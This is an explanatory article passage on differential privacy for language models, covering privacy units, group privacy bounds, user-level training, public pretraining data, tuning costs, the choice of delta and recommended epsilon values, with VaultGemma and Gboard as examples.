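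According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model answers essentially as if it had not been trained on that fact. If many sequences mention the fact, the model can generally supply it, even if it is private. Google adds that the user would be a better privacy unit when developers can tell which data belong to which person.

The choice of privacy unit matters most for people who contribute a lot of data. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, trained models on emails from Enron employees. The median sender had 2 emails in the training data, the average was 13.2, and one sender had 5,049. If each email counts as a record, the same published ε protects the median sender far better than the one who sent 5,049.

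Seven of the 12 experts whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed said that people often overlook the privacy unit. One expert complained that companies claim user-level protection when they mean device-level protection, which counts a person's phone and tablet as two users. Another suggested units such as all of a person's data from one day or one month. With a one-day unit, someone who contributes daily for a year has 365 records.

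### When several records concern the same person

Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records at once. Suppose k records concern you. Removing them one at a time gives a chain of datasets in which each is a neighbour of the next. Let p₀ be the probability of some outcome with all k records, p₁ its probability after removing one, and so on down to pₖ, with none left. The definition gives p₀ ≤ e^ε·p₁ + δ and p₁ ≤ e^ε·p₂ + δ. Putting the second inequality into the first gives p₀ ≤ e^(2ε)·p₂ + e^ε·δ + δ. Continuing to the end of the chain gives

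p₀ ≤ e^(kε)·pₖ + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The bracket has k terms, none larger than e^((k−1)ε), so the k records together have the guarantee (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ). ε grows in proportion to k, but δ grows exponentially. Adding up the bracket exactly gives a smaller δ. Vadhan (2017), in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives a similar bound, k·e^(kε)·δ, and notes that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the factor k.

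VaultGemma's training data contained repeated documents, because the team sampled more heavily from the better sources. A document could appear up to seven times, although in most sources the maximum was below three. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. If every copy fits within one sequence, the formulas give:

| Copies | ε | δ, simple formula | δ, exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
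| 2 | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

A long text raises ε in the same way that repeated copies do. A novel of 130,000 tokens fills about 127 sequences, so the ε for the whole novel is up to 254 even if the training data contains only one copy.

These figures are upper bounds, because the general formula has to hold for every mechanism with the same ε and δ, including ones that leak much more than DP-SGD. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, calculated the guarantee for DP-SGD itself. Each of the k records enters a batch independently with probability q, so a random number j of them are in the batch, and together they shift the sum of gradients by at most j × C. The accountant uses this random shift instead of the shift of C or zero that applies to a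 single record.

Ganesh tested the method with 2,000 steps, a q of 1% and a δ of 10⁻⁶. The group's ε grew almost in proportion to k, even where ε reached about 50. With the general formula and the same fixed δ, it grew exponentially. For σ = 1 and groups of nine or more, Google's TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε, because the general formula required a record-level δ too small for the software to handle.

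The earlier approximation, in which one unlucky step causes any large privacy loss, gives a rough estimate for VaultGemma. With the same assumed 9.5 billion sequences, seven copies of a sequence would have an ε of about 7 at the original δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is half the general formula's ε, with a far smaller δ. The chance that any two copies ever appear in the same batch is about 0.6% over the whole run. Still, an ε of 7 allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 1,100, compared with 7.4 for a sequence that appears once.

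### Protecting everything a user contributes

Developers can protect whole users by limiting each user to k records and adding enough noise for the group guarantee. Alternatively, they can change DP-SGD to sample users instead of records, average the gradients of several records from each user, and clip that average. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) introduced a related method for language models that clips each user's entire update to the model.

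Chua and colleagues compared the two approaches by fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 125 million parameters on the Enron emails and on BookSum, a collection of book summaries in which the privacy unit was a book. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Sampling users gave these results:

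| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 33.4 | 31.0 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| BookSum | 27.3 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

At each ε, the other method came within 0.2 of these figures. The loss is large partly because N now counts people instead of records. The 240,173 training emails came from only about 18,000 senders, and the error from noise is roughly proportional to 1/N. BookSum had fewer than 200 books. Perplexity on BookSum barely changed between ε = 1 and ε = 8, which suggests that the model learned little from the private data at either value. The experiment did not include models with record-level privacy, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the larger privacy unit.

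In theory, training needs less noise if different users' gradients are close together. Chua and colleagues tested an algorithm by Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu that exploits this. It needed less noise only if the gradients were within about a tenth of the clipping norm of each other, but in both datasets they were about a full clipping norm apart.

User-level protection reduces accuracy much less when there are millions of users. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains language models of up to 10 million parameters for Gboard, its Android keyboard. The unit of protection is everything one device contributes. In the older system, phones joined training whenever they were available, so one device could contribute up to eight times in 5,000 steps. In the new system, phones upload encrypted data once, and a program on Google's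 servers spreads each device's contributions evenly and limits them to three. For the same guarantee, σ fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

Google then tested a model from the new system on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed was about the same as with the existing model, although the new model's guarantee was stronger. Daly and colleagues state the guarantees in ρ, the measure that the Census Bureau used, as 0.215 for the new model and 0.641 for the old one. The noise is Gaussian and the calculation does not include any privacy gain from random sampling, so ρ equals μ²/2. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε is about 4.1 for the new model and 7.5 for the old one. Daly and colleagues describe the new privacy budget as three times smaller, but because ρ depends on the square of μ, ε fell by less than half.

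The new system also lets outsiders check how Google applies the guarantee. Only programs that Google has published in a public log can decrypt the data, and only inside protected hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that such hardware has known security weaknesses.

### Data outside the guarantee

When a developer fine-tunes a public model privately, ε covers only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, object to calling the result private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹². When a man called Peter W. types his name, the model completes his phone number. The company replies that the guarantee held because the number came from the pretraining data. The company is fictional, but GPT-2 had memorised the number from a document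 that Peter W. submitted to the government years earlier.

Some people whose information appears in training data never chose to publish it. GPT-2's training data included a transcript of a chat about sensitive political topics, and the participants probably did not know anyone had recorded it.

Tramèr and colleagues reject the argument that the harm comes from whoever put the information online, because a model can spread it to places where its owner never expected it. They compare this to doxxing, in which someone collects a person's scattered details and posts them together. They also disagree that companies only need to explain the guarantee better, because people already find differential privacy hard to understand, and dividing data into protected and unprotected tiers makes it harder. They fear that people will lose trust in differential privacy even where it covers all the data, as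 in a census.

The objection is to how companies describe their models, not to the mathematics. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme example of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the web, which classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 96.2% accuracy without training on any of them. Its ε and δ for CIFAR-10 are therefore exactly zero, but the web images have no protection.

A developer could pretrain only on public data that pose little risk. Tramèr and colleagues suggest carefully curated sources such as Wikipedia, or data whose owners have explicitly agreed to this use, but they leave open whether such data would help as much. Bao and Bindschaedler point out that pretraining helps most when the public data resemble the private data, but the more alike they are, the harder it is to believe that the public data are harmless.

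Developers can also apply differential privacy to pretraining, as Google did with VaultGemma. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) supports private pretraining because data that seem safe may not be, but it keeps some public data to reduce the loss of quality. It cites a case in which GPT-2, trained at ε = 3 without public data, scored 15.5 on BLEU, a measure of how closely generated text matches human references. The score without privacy was 65.7.

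Even when a model is pretrained privately, its ε may not cover every part of it. VaultGemma uses the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, as earlier Gemma models, and Google built its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens without differential privacy. The ε of 2 therefore doesn't cover anything that the vocabulary reveals about the text used to build it. The vocabulary probably reveals much less than a model's parameters would, but a rare string that has its own token probably appeared in that text.

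A training guarantee also doesn't cover what people type into the finished model. Tramèr and colleagues note that the most accurate private models tend to be too large to run on a phone, so users have to send their text to a company's servers.

### Tuning on the private data

Developers often train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the best. Each run that uses the private data adds to the privacy loss. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with an ε of 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a μ of 0.27 if the noise is Gaussian. Together the runs have a μ of √20 × 0.27, or 1.2, which gives an ε of about 5.5 at the same δ.

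Publishing only the best version reveals less than publishing all 20, but it can still reveal much more than a single run. Suppose the developer publishes the best of m versions and its accuracy. That accuracy is low only if all m versions have low accuracy. With pure differential privacy, your record can change the probability that each version has low accuracy by a factor of up to e^ε, so it can change the probability that all m do by a factor of up to e^(mε).

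In 2019 Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar found a way to avoid most of this privacy loss. After each trial, the developer stops with a fixed probability, so the number of trials is random. If each trial, including its scoring, satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε, the privacy loss from publishing the best result is at most 3ε, however many trials the developer expects to run. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke later extended this result to the Rényi bounds that are common in DP-SGD.

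Many published values of ε cover only the final run. Chua and colleagues, for example, tried various learning rates, batch sizes, clipping norms and step counts, and reported the best result for each method at the ε of a single run. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a company that did the same with its customers' data would understate ε. Daly and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only one configuration for each model, though better settings might have improved accuracy. They suggest that the server program could search for good settings itself. If it published only the best result, Liu and Talwar's method could limit the privacy loss from the search.

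### Is delta small enough?

The usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/N, but developers do not always follow it. McKenna and colleagues used a δ of 10⁻⁸, which is 1/N for a dataset of 100 million people, and described this as a common choice. They also stress that N must count people, not examples, if each person can contribute several examples. Gomez and colleagues describe stricter conventions, such as setting δ to 1/N raised to a power greater than one, or to a value small enough for cryptography.

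One of the experts in the study by Dibia and colleagues suggested a δ of 1/√N, which is far too large for a dataset of any size. With a million records, δ would be 0.001, and a mechanism that published each record with that probability would expose 1,000 people on average.

VaultGemma's number of training sequences, N, isn't public, but the estimates of 9.5 to 12.7 billion put N × δ between 1.0 and 1.4. A mechanism that published each sequence in full with probability δ would therefore publish about one per run. VaultGemma's noise is Gaussian, though, so a rare, unlucky draw increases the privacy loss gradually instead of revealing the whole sequence.

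For a dataset of 9.5 billion sequences, the approximation based on one unlucky step gives a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ that a given sequence's privacy loss exceeds 2. About six sequences would exceed that limit in a typical run, even if every gradient had the full clipped length and an attacker saw every step. The chance that any sequence's loss exceeds 4 is about one in 2,000. A loss of 4 would raise an attacker's suspicion from 1% to about 36%, which is a real leak, though the attacker would still be far from certain.

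The same training run also satisfies a guarantee with ε = 4 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁴, for which N × δ is about 0.0001. VaultGemma's N × δ is therefore large mostly because of which pair Google chose to publish.

### What values do experts recommend?

In their 2023 survey of private machine learning, Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues called an ε of at most 1 a strong formal guarantee and an ε of at most 10 a reasonable one. Above 10, they considered the formal guarantee weak or absent.

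The experts Dibia and colleagues interviewed mentioned ε values from 0.001 to 20. Five of the 12 considered values of 4 or less common or ideal. One said there is basically no privacy above 10, but another accepted values up to 20 for data with many dimensions. Dibia and colleagues used the interviews to design a privacy label similar to a nutrition label. Its first layer would give the public the main facts, such as ε and the privacy unit, and a second layer would hold technical details such as the clipping norm. A few experts also wanted a label to mention group privacy and any public data the developer used.

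In its 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees (SP 800-226), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes a pyramid with ε and the privacy unit at the top. These depend on the layers below, which include correct algorithms, security and how an organisation collects its data. The guidelines do not set a single limit for ε.

Comparing values of ε without considering what data each one covers can give the wrong ranking. VaultGemma's ε of 2 covers about a page and a half of text, while the new Gboard model's ε of 4.1 covers everything from one device. Someone with ten distinctive pages in VaultGemma's data could therefore have weaker protection than a Gboard user, despite the lower ε. The 2020 census release has an ε of 17.44, which covers the contents of one person's or one household's record.

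### Does a very large epsilon protect anyone?

Researchers disagree about whether an ε far above 10 gives meaningful protection, mostly because they are considering different attacks. Those who say it does argue that it still protects against reconstruction.

Suppose an attacker tries to guess a secret in your record, and would be right with probability κ if your record were not in the training data. As with the photograph of a rare subtype, the definition limits the attacker's chance of success to

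e^ε × κ + δ

The more possible values the secret has, the smaller κ is and the larger an ε the data can tolerate. The limits below assume that δ is negligible, and use the second limit on membership tests wherever it is tighter:

| Secret | Chance of guessing without your record | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 50% | 93% | 99.98% | practically 100% |
| A date of birth | 1 in 30,000 | 0.02% | 10% | practically 100% |
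| Ten random digits | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 3.4 million | 5% |
| A random 128-bit key | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 9 × 10⁻³⁶ | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ |

In 2022 Borja Balle, Giovanni Cherubin and Jamie Hayes tested this kind of attack by giving the attacker every training record except one, and showed that it could reconstruct the missing record from the model. Differential privacy stopped the attack with so little noise that accuracy hardly fell. In 2024 Alexander Ziller and colleagues reported similar results for medical images. Training with very large values of ε prevented their reconstruction attacks with almost no loss of accuracy, and they concluded that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

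Such results support adding some noise even when a small ε would ruin the model. But once ε exceeds the logarithm of 1/κ, the formula no longer limits the attacker, and the only evidence of protection is that the attacks tried have failed. An attacker who already knows most of a record also starts with a much larger κ. For example, someone who has a patient's scan and wants to learn one diagnosis from the accompanying report may have only two or three possible answers to choose from.

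The sceptics are mainly concerned with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether someone's record was in the training data. McKenna and colleagues consider ε = 1,000 meaningless against this attack, and the definition alone allows the attacker to be nearly certain even at ε = 8. The full trade-off curve can give a tighter limit on the attacker's success, but that limit also becomes useless as ε grows. At the hospital that trained only on patients with one disease, membership reveals the diagnosis, so a guarantee that only prevents reconstruction would not protect those patients.
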